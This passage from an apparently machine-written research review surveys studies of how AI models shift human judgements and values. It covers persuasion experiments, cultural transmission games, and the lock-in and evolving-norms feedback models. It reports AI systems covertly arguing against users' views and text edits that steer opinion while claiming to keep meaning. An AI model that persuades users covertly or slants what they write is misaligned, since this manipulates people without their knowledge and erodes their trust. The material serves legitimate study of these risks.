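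Next, 50 new people judged sets of faces alone, and answered "more sad" 50% of the time. For each of 300 more sets, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs 33% of the time. The answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted. By the last of six blocks, 61% of these first answers were "more sad", about three-quarters of the way from the starting rate to the network's rate.

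When people replaced the network, the bias did not grow. Participants who had studied the first group's answers were no more biased than that group, and another group who saw these participants' answers did not become more biased either.

People changed their judgements less in another task, where they estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points shifted the estimates of 50 people by about 5 points, a fifth of its bias. In a related experiment with 120 people, an accurate algorithm improved people's judgement as much as a biased one distorted it. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so they would have had trouble correcting for the biased one.

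Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgement. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, both before and after seeing these pictures three at a time for a second and a half. They chose the white man 32% of the time before and 38% after. A control group who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

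These experiments covered only one pass through the loop. Nobody trained a second network on answers from people the first had influenced, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the bias lasts.

### How much weight people give to a model's opinions

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI models can also change people's opinions, which people might hold more firmly than a guess about a crowd of faces. In experiments with 6,923 people, the models changed minds more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The advantage seems to come from how much information a model can supply quickly. After coaching, human experts could match a model limited to human writing speed and length.

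In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. On a two-choice question, the covert arguments shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

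The weight in the formula is the distance a person moves divided by the distance between her and the model. Neither percentage measures that, so 0.01 and 0.21 can't be used as the lowest and highest weights that people put on a model's views. A shift of 21 points could mean that a fifth of people changed their minds completely, or that many people near the middle moved slightly. Even if everyone moved 21 points on the scale from kindness to honesty, from 30 to 51, the weight would be 0.53 if the model were at 70 and 0.30 if it were at 100.

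The 1-point figure also combines how often people encountered the arguments with how far they accepted them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, treat receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. The average shift would be 1 point if covert arguments were as convincing as the open conversation but reached only one person in 21, or if they reached everyone and almost nobody accepted them. People who often ask a model about moral questions could change a great deal in the first case but would barely change in the second.

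The chatbot also argued against whatever each participant believed, so it pushed people on opposite sides in opposite directions. A model with a stable leaning would push everyone toward the same position, even if it wasn't instructed to persuade them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that spoken conversations with a model shifted opinions without such an instruction.

Deciding what counts as one turn is also difficult. In the formula, a turn covers everything a person hears from the model before she passes something on, which could be one conversation or a year of them. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points toward her on a 100-point scale. If each conversation had a weight of 0.04 and the effects added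 up without fading, 17 conversations would take a person halfway to the model's position. The eight-week experiment gives some reason to doubt that arguments people encounter in passing add up this way.

Talking to an AI can also make people less confident in their views without changing their position. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, this effect lasted up to 21 days, while conversations meant to make people more confident failed to do so. People who are less confident give more weight to what they hear next, whether from an AI or another person.

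These uncertainties leave a wide range of possible outcomes. Suppose people's prior is at 30, the model's is at 70, and the model takes half its position from people. If people give the model's position a weight of 0.04, they settle at 31. If the weight is 0.2, as the dots experiment might suggest, they settle at 34, and if it is 0.75, as with the faces, they settle at 54.

### Believing something without repeating it

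Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured both what people absorbed from an AI and what they passed on in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The model changed belief substantially in both directions. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, only the arguments against the theory had much effect on what they wrote. Perhaps people were embarrassed to repeat a claim they only half believed. A transmission chain could lose such a claim when people pass on what they heard, even if the model had convinced everyone.

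People may be more willing to pass on an argument when they think an AI wrote it. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment that found this for arguments against people's own position.

### A strategy that outlasted the machines

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a machine's contribution can survive many handovers between people. They used a game in which players collect points by making ten moves through a network, seeing only the rewards for their next possible moves. Players who always take the best immediate reward can earn at most 2,000 points, while those who accept three early losses of 50 points can reach rewards of 400 points each and earn up to 2,650. People rarely discover this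 second strategy because they dislike losses.

The researchers created 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations were entirely human. In the other half, three of the eight players in the first generation were small neural networks that had found the better strategy after a few minutes of training. A total of 1,155 people took part.

From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's solutions to four networks, copied each one, and then tried the same network alone. Finally, they solved four new networks for the next generation to study. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

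In the human-only populations, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, 90% of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher. The strategy lasted until the final generation in nine of these 15 populations. In the other six, some people learned it from the machines, but later generations lost it.

By the last generation, every player in the populations that began with machines could trace their teachers back to a machine, even in the six populations that had lost the strategy. Widespread learning from AI therefore doesn't show that people have kept what the AI taught. Even where the strategy survived, not everyone used it. The average advantage over human-only populations, across all 15 populations that began with machines, fell from 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the fifth.

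Many people also understood the strategy. In each generation after the first, about 30% to 50% of people wrote that one should deliberately accept losses. The researchers did not show these notes to the next generation, so each generation had to work out the idea from its teachers' moves.

### Why an earlier contribution faded

An experiment from the same research centre had the opposite result. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) used a similar game with 177 people and 1,600 chains of eight players. In half the chains, an algorithm took the second turn. It was about as skilled as a person but far more willing to accept large losses. On networks where people's dislike of losses was a handicap, the person after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than people in comparable human chains. The next person scored about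 13 points more, which could be chance, and later players had no advantage.

The participants copied high-scoring solutions more often, but at the same score they copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm than from a person. They did not know that an algorithm had played, so they weren't rejecting it for being a machine. They also copied less from other people whose solutions included many large losses, so their dislike of losses affected what they learned as well as what they would have tried alone.

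The most important difference between the two experiments is probably that people in the 2025 experiment could choose a teacher. Suppose a learner has a 50% chance of picking up a strategy from someone who uses it. In a single chain, the strategy has a 6% chance of surviving four handovers. Now suppose that one player in a generation of eight uses it, and that each of eight new learners sees the scores of five players and chooses the best. Each learner has a five-in-eight chance of seeing the skilled player, so on average 2.5 of them learn the strategy, which is enough for it to spread. If each learner had to copy a randomly chosen player, the average would be 0.5.

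The simulation that accompanied the 2025 experiment supports this explanation. When learners chose the best of five teachers, machines helped the population keep strategies that people would rarely discover, but the machines made no lasting difference when learners copied someone at random.

The later experiment also gave people more help. They had four demonstrations with practice and feedback, while participants in the 2022 experiment watched one 15-second animation before playing. In the later experiment, the machines' strategy also had a larger advantage, and part of people's pay depended on how well their own learners did. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time with people, so how much each contributed is unknown.

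Moral views seldom come with a score, so people may learn them from whoever seems kind, confident or popular. A moral view that a model contributed only once would therefore probably fade, as the algorithm's solutions did in the 2022 study.

But people can consult a model repeatedly. In simulations for the 2022 experiment, a single algorithm's contribution disappeared, while algorithms mixed in throughout the chain sustained part of the improvement. The same holds on the scale from kindness to honesty. Suppose people have a prior of 30 and give a weight of 0.6 to what they hear. If only the first person consults a model, which is at 70, that person moves to 54, the next to 44, and the following two to 39 and 35. If everyone instead gets half their input from the model and half from the previous person, they settle at 47.

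### Whether people resist

These calculations leave out people's ability to resist influence. People can choose whom to listen to, discount what they know came from an AI, and avoid sounding like everyone else.

People can decline to talk to a chatbot, and this does limit political persuasion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters one American campaign targeted with chatbots replied. Velez and colleagues likewise argue that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is weaker for personal advice, because a man who asks a model whether to tell his brother a painful truth has started the conversation himself and wants an opinion. Also, when people could choose their teachers in the network game, nearly all of them chose machines.

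The evidence that people discount AI is weak. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, people switched to the network's answer in 33% of disagreements when they knew it came from an AI, but in only 17% when they were told it came from another person. Telling people that human answers came from an AI raised switching from 11% to 32%. For opinions, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which the label made no difference.

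*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) found that people were more easily persuaded when they believed they were talking to an AI. An AI wrote all the replies in these studies, whatever the researchers told participants. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they thought they were unlikely to persuade it.

Warning people about a chatbot's motive or bias works better than an AI label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its estimated effect on all 60 political issues tested, while an AI label had a small effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned some of 2,144 Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and the warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. A reduction of that size would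 lower a weight of 0.3 to about 0.22, so people in the earlier example would settle at 35 instead of 37.

Some people move away from a model whose values clash with theirs. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), an exploratory study of views on defence spending, a third of conservatives took a more extreme position after talking to a chatbot that argued for cuts. Over half of liberals did so after talking to one that argued for increases. The formula can't represent this because it assumes a person's weight is never negative. A model that provoked such reactions could divide people instead of drawing them all toward its position. But people can only react against a leaning they notice, and they may not notice one if a model softens its advice only slightly in each answer.

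The anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, who also studied ChatGPT's biases in retelling stories, is more confident that culture can resist becoming uniform. In the Chinese newspaper article *Is AI Making Culture and Cognition More Uniform?*, Liu Xia (2026) reports Acerbi's view that new small-scale cultures keep appearing even as globalisation reduces the number of languages. People want to be distinctive, and some now avoid words and phrases that sound like AI.

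That is good evidence that people resist an AI's style, but someone can follow a model's advice even after removing every telltale phrase from it. Liu also describes an experiment in which an autocomplete tool, secretly instructed to favour or oppose social media, still affected users' opinions weeks later.

A desire to be different also does more to preserve the differences between people than to keep their average from shifting. If three people at 10, 30 and 50 on the scale from kindness to honesty each move 20 points toward honesty, the differences between them stay the same, but their average rises from 30 to 50.

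## Two mathematical models of a society that learns from its AI

Two mathematical models predict that a society whose people learn from an AI that also learns from them could become certain of something false or fall behind a changing world. In both models the AI has no leaning of its own, so neither covers the danger, suggested by research on chains of learners, that people's values drift toward the AI's. Adding one term to one of the models introduces that danger.

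### Counting the same evidence again and again

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues describe a group of people and AI models trying to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each member takes a measurement with some random error and hears other members' latest estimates and how confident they are in them. This confidence can be expressed as the number of measurements an estimate seems to be based on.

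A table called the trust matrix lists how much each member trusts each of the others. With a trust of 1, a listener accepts another member's confidence as stated. With a trust of 0.1, she treats an estimate that rests on 100 measurements as though it rested on ten. Her own confidence is then

confidence = her own measurements + trust × the other's stated confidence, summed over everyone she listens to

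For people and AI, people learn only from one AI model, which learns from all of them. The model's trust in a person represents how strongly it learns from her preferences.

The model's estimate already includes what people in this group told it a round earlier, so they count the same information twice when they rely on it, like the jurors who counted one trial twice. The model then learns from their inflated confidence and returns it to everyone, and they count it again.

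Suppose 100 people and one model all trust each other at 0.2. After 20 rounds they have taken 2,020 measurements between them, but each person is as confident as if she had taken more than a million, so one more measurement hardly affects what she believes.

Qiu and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on the matrix's spectral radius, which is roughly the factor by which the loop multiplies confidence in each round. If it is above 1, the group has no chance of converging on the truth, however many measurements it takes. If it is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and everyone eventually finds the truth. For one model and many people,

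spectral radius = √(number of people × people's trust in the model × the model's trust in each person)

In the example this is 2, so confidence roughly doubles every round. With 100 people, mutual trust only has to exceed 0.1 for the group to lock in a false belief. The result also holds when trust varies between people and changes slowly over time, as long as the loop keeps amplifying.

"False" here means only that the belief isn't exactly true. In the example, the group's permanent error would typically be less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement, because the early errors of 100 people mostly cancel out. The group would have a good estimate but far too much confidence in it. This overconfidence would do the most harm if the right answer later changed, because nobody would notice.

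Lower trust prevents this but wastes evidence. At a trust of 0.05, each person has the equivalent of 1.4 measurements for every one she takes herself, whereas perfect sharing would give her 101.

The threshold also depends on how training combines people's views. In the formula, each extra user adds to the total, so with a billion users almost any level of trust would be enough for the loop to amplify. If a developer gave 100 people together the weight of one trusted source, the model's trust in each would be 0.01, and the loop would amplify only if people trusted the model more than their own measurements. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that people may give less weight to a poll of five million than to a private talk with five friends.

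### Teaching a model to recognise old evidence

Learners can avoid double counting if they know where their evidence came from. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* with two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The models read reports about a yes-or-no question, and each prompt stated which reports merely relayed earlier ones.

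The researchers first trained both models on the correct probabilities for a range of examples, but the models still treated repetition as evidence. After eight relays of the same observation, their answers had shifted by an average of about one unit of log-odds, enough to turn a probability of 50% into about 73%. A second kind of training also penalised the models for changing their answer when a report added nothing new. This reduced the shift by about 90%, so the same 50% would become only 52% or 53%. The models still responded to new evidence, and more consistently than before.

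Huang and colleagues then simulated a feedback loop in which a more confident model made simulated people repeat its claims more often. The improved training again reduced the resulting shift. But the prompts told the models which reports were copies. Pretraining text seldom has such labels, and users may not remember that an opinion they give came from a model.

### Simulated debaters and real ChatGPT users

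Qiu and colleagues also tested their hypothesis with 100 people simulated by GPT-4.1 Nano. Each held a view on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. In every round, they consulted an "authority" that had read the group's views, then updated their own. Another model scored each view from 0 to 1.

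On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. Views on Ginsburg started divided, with an average near 0.5, and were tightly clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The instructions probably contributed to this, because they described the authority as an expert and told the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex.

An earlier design shows how much such details matter. Simulated users added what they had learned from an AI tutor to a shared list, and the program kept only the 100 items they ranked highest. In two of three runs, the list collapsed onto a single topic, research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. When the researchers removed the 100-item limit, the list no longer collapsed. They concluded that the limit, more than the feedback loop, had caused the collapse, so they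 dropped the design.

The evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers used AI to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. They counted concepts as more diverse when two chosen at random tended to lie farther apart in the tree. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

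Among these concepts, diversity in users' messages fell over the year for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. The researchers also checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new model version trained on newer human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study, although other measures gave mixed results for one switch. They then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them. In all six variants of this analysis, a new model version was associated with lower diversity, but only two of the results were statistically reliable.

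Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may ask a new version about different things because it is good at different tasks. The researchers propose randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. They also leave open how strongly fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without human data would counteract the loop.

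The topics people ask about are also a poor guide to their values. Someone who asks about abortion every week may have completely changed her mind about it. And a fall in diversity wouldn't show whether a group had entrenched its own views or everyone had moved toward the model's.

### An assistant that remembers who its user was

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, published by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind in July 2026, models a society in which every person has a personal AI assistant. The paper uses "the environment" to mean the values that would serve people best in current conditions, and these values keep changing. In the main simulations, 1,000 people follow these changes on 60 scales, 40 common to the whole society and 20 specific to local groups.

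Call a person's values *V*, the assistant's picture of them *M*, and the environment *E*. At each step, the assistant moves its picture part of the way toward the person's current values:

new *M* = *M* + tracking rate × (*V* − *M*)

Four forces act on the person's values: the assistant's picture, the average values of their social contacts, feedback from the environment, and small random changes that represent the person's own exploration.

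new *V* = *V* + AI influence × (*M* − *V*) + social influence × (contacts' average − *V*) + learning rate × (*E* − *V*) + a random change

The default rates are 0.1 for tracking and AI influence, and 0.05 for social influence and learning. Tomašev and colleagues call AI influence "alignment strength" because they expect people to trust an assistant more when it acts on its picture of their values. They acknowledge that the term is unusual.

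Because the picture is always slightly out of date, the assistant pulls its user toward the person they used to be. If the environment moves at a steady speed, the user's values end up behind it by

delay = (AI influence + tracking rate) / (tracking rate × learning rate)

The average delay is 20 steps with no AI influence, 40 with the default rates, and 100 with an AI influence of 0.4. Friends don't shorten it if everyone faces the same environment, because they hold back the people ahead as much as they help the people behind.

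Tomašev and colleagues proved that any increase in a constant AI influence makes people worse off under these conditions, so the best level is as close to zero as possible. This is largely because the assistant in the model never tells anyone anything new about the environment, so its influence can only hold them back.

The delay matters more if society's institutions also respond to people's values. Suppose the environment moves 5% of the way toward the population's average at each step, while outside events push it forward. Without AI influence, the environment changes at half the speed those events alone would produce, and with the default assistant, at a third. The paper calls this "double stagnation".

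### The trust trap

People in this model use their assistants more when the assistants agree with them:

probability of use = *e*^(−5 × gap²)

The gap is the distance between a person's values and the assistant's estimate of those values. At a gap of 0.5, people use the assistant 29% of the time. If flattery made them feel only a fifth of the penalty for disagreement, they would use the assistant 78% of the time.

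The distance from the environment doesn't appear in this formula. A person can therefore keep relying on an assistant when both are equally out of date, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. During steady change, the gap depends only on the speed of change and the tracking rate. At the default settings it is 0.02, and people use the assistant 99.8% of the time. Raising AI influence from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves both figures unchanged but increases the delay from 40 steps to 100, so a company that monitored usage would see no sign of the problem.

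However, the basic equations make the trap look harder to escape than it would be. In these equations, usage affects how well people do, but the assistant still influences their values at full strength even if they stop using it. A real person who gave up on an assistant would presumably escape its influence.

The researchers propose adaptive alignment, in which AI influence weakens when a person is far from the environment and recovers once they have caught up. In a simulation of a sudden change, this freed people who stayed stuck near their old values under constant influence. Lowering the influence wasn't enough by itself, because the assistant's model of the user remained out of date and pulled them back when its influence returned. Temporarily raising the tracking rate as well mostly solved this.

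To do any of this, an assistant would have to know how far its user is from the values that suit current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues say a real system would need a substitute for this measurement. They also assume that the environment always changes for the better, but concede that strong attachment to old values could protect people from a harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights.

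### Whether an assistant should learn quickly

A faster tracking rate reduces the delay even without these adjustments. With an AI influence of 0.4, raising the tracking rate from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the delay from 100 steps to 40. However, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that fast learning can be harmful. In its model, each person receives one piece of evidence about a fixed fact at the start, then repeatedly averages their belief with their neighbours' beliefs and the output of a single AI. The AI's output is a weighted average of everyone's beliefs, which the AI has already influenced.

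If this AI updates slowly enough, a developer can choose training weights that improve the group's final belief in a wide range of social networks, but if it updates too quickly, practically no choice of weights does so reliably. People in a large, close-knit group hear one another's evidence many times. A fast AI learns the resulting distortion and sends it back to everyone.

The two papers differ mainly in when evidence arrives. In the DeepMind model, the environment keeps supplying new evidence, so relying on an old picture of the user is a disadvantage. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, all the evidence arrives at the start, and afterwards beliefs only mix with one another. Values could fit either case. An assistant should probably update quickly when its user has learned something from experience, and slowly when she is repeating what everyone around her says. To tell these apart,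 it would have to know where her belief came from.

### Delay is different from a pull toward the AI

The assistant in the DeepMind model has no prior, unlike a learner in a chain of iterated learning. If the environment stops changing, the assistant's picture of the user's values catches up with them, the pull between the two disappears, and the user's values come to match the environment exactly. The assistant affects how long this takes, but not which values the user ends up with.

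In the equations in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, neither the people nor the model has a prior, and every measurement is correct on average. The permanent error comes from chance in the early rounds, so over many repetitions the group's estimate would be too high as often as too low.

If the model were biased, though, the loop would pass some of that bias on to people. In the earlier example of 100 people with a mutual trust of 0.2, if the model's measurements were always 10 points too high, people would settle about one point too high. That is roughly ten times the error that the model's 1% share of the measurements would justify. If people instead trusted the model completely and it trusted each of them at 0.04, the spectral radius would still be 2, but the error would rise to three or four points. So two societies could be equally prone to lock-in and still differ greatly in how much of the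 AI's bias they absorb.

The simulations behind the hypothesis may contain such a bias, because real language models have leanings. In one version, the simulated people followed a simple mathematical rule, and a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, combined their beliefs. The people were undecided at first about whether Barack Obama was a good president, but ended up 89% sure that he was. In another, a group went from strongly agreeing with a statement to strongly disagreeing with it.

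A loop that only entrenched existing views would be unlikely to reverse them. These shifts look more like movement toward a language model's attractor, though small random differences that the loop amplified could also explain the Obama result. Repeating the simulation many times from an even split would help distinguish the two explanations, because a bias should send most groups to the same side, while chance should send some each way.

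### Giving the assistant a bias

Adding one term to the DeepMind model is enough to represent an assistant with its own leaning. Tomašev and colleagues include a version of this term in an appendix, where it moves every assistant toward a fixed set of developer-defined values, such as a written constitution. They show that this makes people in different groups more alike even if the groups never meet.

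What follows is an original illustration that applies the same idea to a bias from any source, with invented numbers and a single scale. At each step, the assistant's picture moves 10% of the way toward its user's values and 10% of the way toward a fixed bias, *B*. AI influence is 0.3, the learning rate is 0.1, and there is no social influence or random change:

new *M* = *M* + 0.1 × (*V* − *M*) + 0.1 × (*B* − *M*)

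new *V* = *V* + 0.3 × (*M* − *V*) + 0.1 × (*E* − *V*)

When *M* stops changing, it lies halfway between *V* and *B*. Putting that into the equation for *V* gives

0.15 × (*B* − *V*) + 0.1 × (*E* − *V*) = 0

*V* = 0.6*B* + 0.4*E*

Without the bias term, *V* = *E*. Suppose the environment is at 30 on the scale from kindness to honesty, and the assistant's bias is at 70. Users who start at 30 reach 43.5 after ten steps and about 50 after twenty, and they settle at 54. The environment stays at 30 throughout, so the gap is no longer a delay and will not close with time.

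The environment has the role that outside evidence has in an alternating chain. The result therefore depends on how much people learn from it, as well as on the assistant:

| Change to the example | Bias's share of the end point | Users settle at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 54 |
| AI influence falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 33% | 43 |
| Learning from the environment rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 33% | 43 |
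| The assistant tracks its user at 0.9 instead of 0.1 | 23% | 39 |
| Half of what people learn about the environment comes through the assistant | 78% | 61 |

The last row uses another extension from Tomašev and colleagues, in which the assistant filters what its user learns about the world. People who ask an assistant to explain the consequences of their choices would have less independent evidence for correcting the assistant.

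The trust trap remains in a milder form. At the end point, the assistant's picture is at 62 and its user is at 54. This is a gap of 0.16 on the paper's scale, which runs from −1 to 1, so people would still use the assistant 88% of the time.

A shared bias also reduces diversity. If one group's environment is at 10 and another's is at 50, the groups stay 40 points apart when their assistants have no bias. With a shared bias at 70, the groups settle at 46 and 62, which are 16 points apart.

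### How much of this researchers can measure

The rates in these models are mostly assumptions. In the extended model, doubling every rate makes people settle faster but at the same end point. That end point depends only on the positions of *B* and *E* and on two ratios: AI influence to learning from the environment, which is 3 in the example, and the bias rate to the tracking rate, which is 1. Researchers could estimate these ratios without deciding how long a step lasts.

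The ratio of bias to tracking seems the easiest to measure. A researcher could give an assistant long histories with one user at 20 on the scale and another at 80, then ask it to advise each on new cases. If its advice were at 45 and 75, it would have kept half of the difference between the users, so the rates of bias and tracking would be equal, and its bias would be at 70.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did something similar with edited text in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts on contested subjects while keeping their meaning. The edits still shifted the opinions expressed in the posts, for example toward gun control. The opinions the models gave when asked directly predicted these shifts only moderately well. On atheism, for instance, those opinions were favourable, but the edits tended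 to make posts less favourable.

A bias measured this way may not last. Tsirtsis and colleagues also studied how Grok explains posts about abortion on the social network X, and found a pro-life lean. They traced it mainly to one of X's four guidelines for this task, which tells Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. Without that guideline, the lean was no longer statistically reliable. X could therefore change *B* quickly by editing the guideline.

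The human side is harder to measure. The researchers put one model's measured edits into a simulation of about 80,000 people on a real Twitter network. The long-run change in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the bias the model would introduce by editing everyone's original opinion once. But they had to assume how stubborn people are. In a simplified version of their model, where everyone uses the AI,

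amplification = (1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*))

Here *s* is the weight people keep on their original opinion, and *m* is the share of an opinion that survives an edit. If *m* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.5, the long-run change is about 0.9 times the one-off bias. If *s* is 0.1 instead, the change is 4.7 times the bias. This fivefold uncertainty comes from *s*, which describes people, so even a perfect measurement of the AI would not reduce it.

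Even a good measurement of the AI's average influence can mislead, because people may differ in how much it affects them. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people could revise their beliefs, and found that their reported beliefs often didn't visibly move. Some people may have changed their minds too little to move a slider, and others not at all. Suppose the average AI influence of 0.3 in the extended model comes from 60% of people with an influence of 0.5 and 40% whom the assistant never affects. The population's average would then settle at 47 instead of 54, with one group near 59 and the other at 30.

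To apply the lock-in model, researchers would need to estimate people's trust in the AI and the AI's trust in each person. Experiments on how much people take from an AI give a very wide range for people's trust. The AI's trust depends on how a company collects feedback, weights it and uses it in training, which outsiders usually can't see. It may also differ greatly between a user who clicks on every answer and one who never does.

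The environment is the hardest thing to measure. Researchers could estimate it for the use of a new medicine from what happens to patients, but for honesty and kindness they would first have to decide which outcomes count as good.
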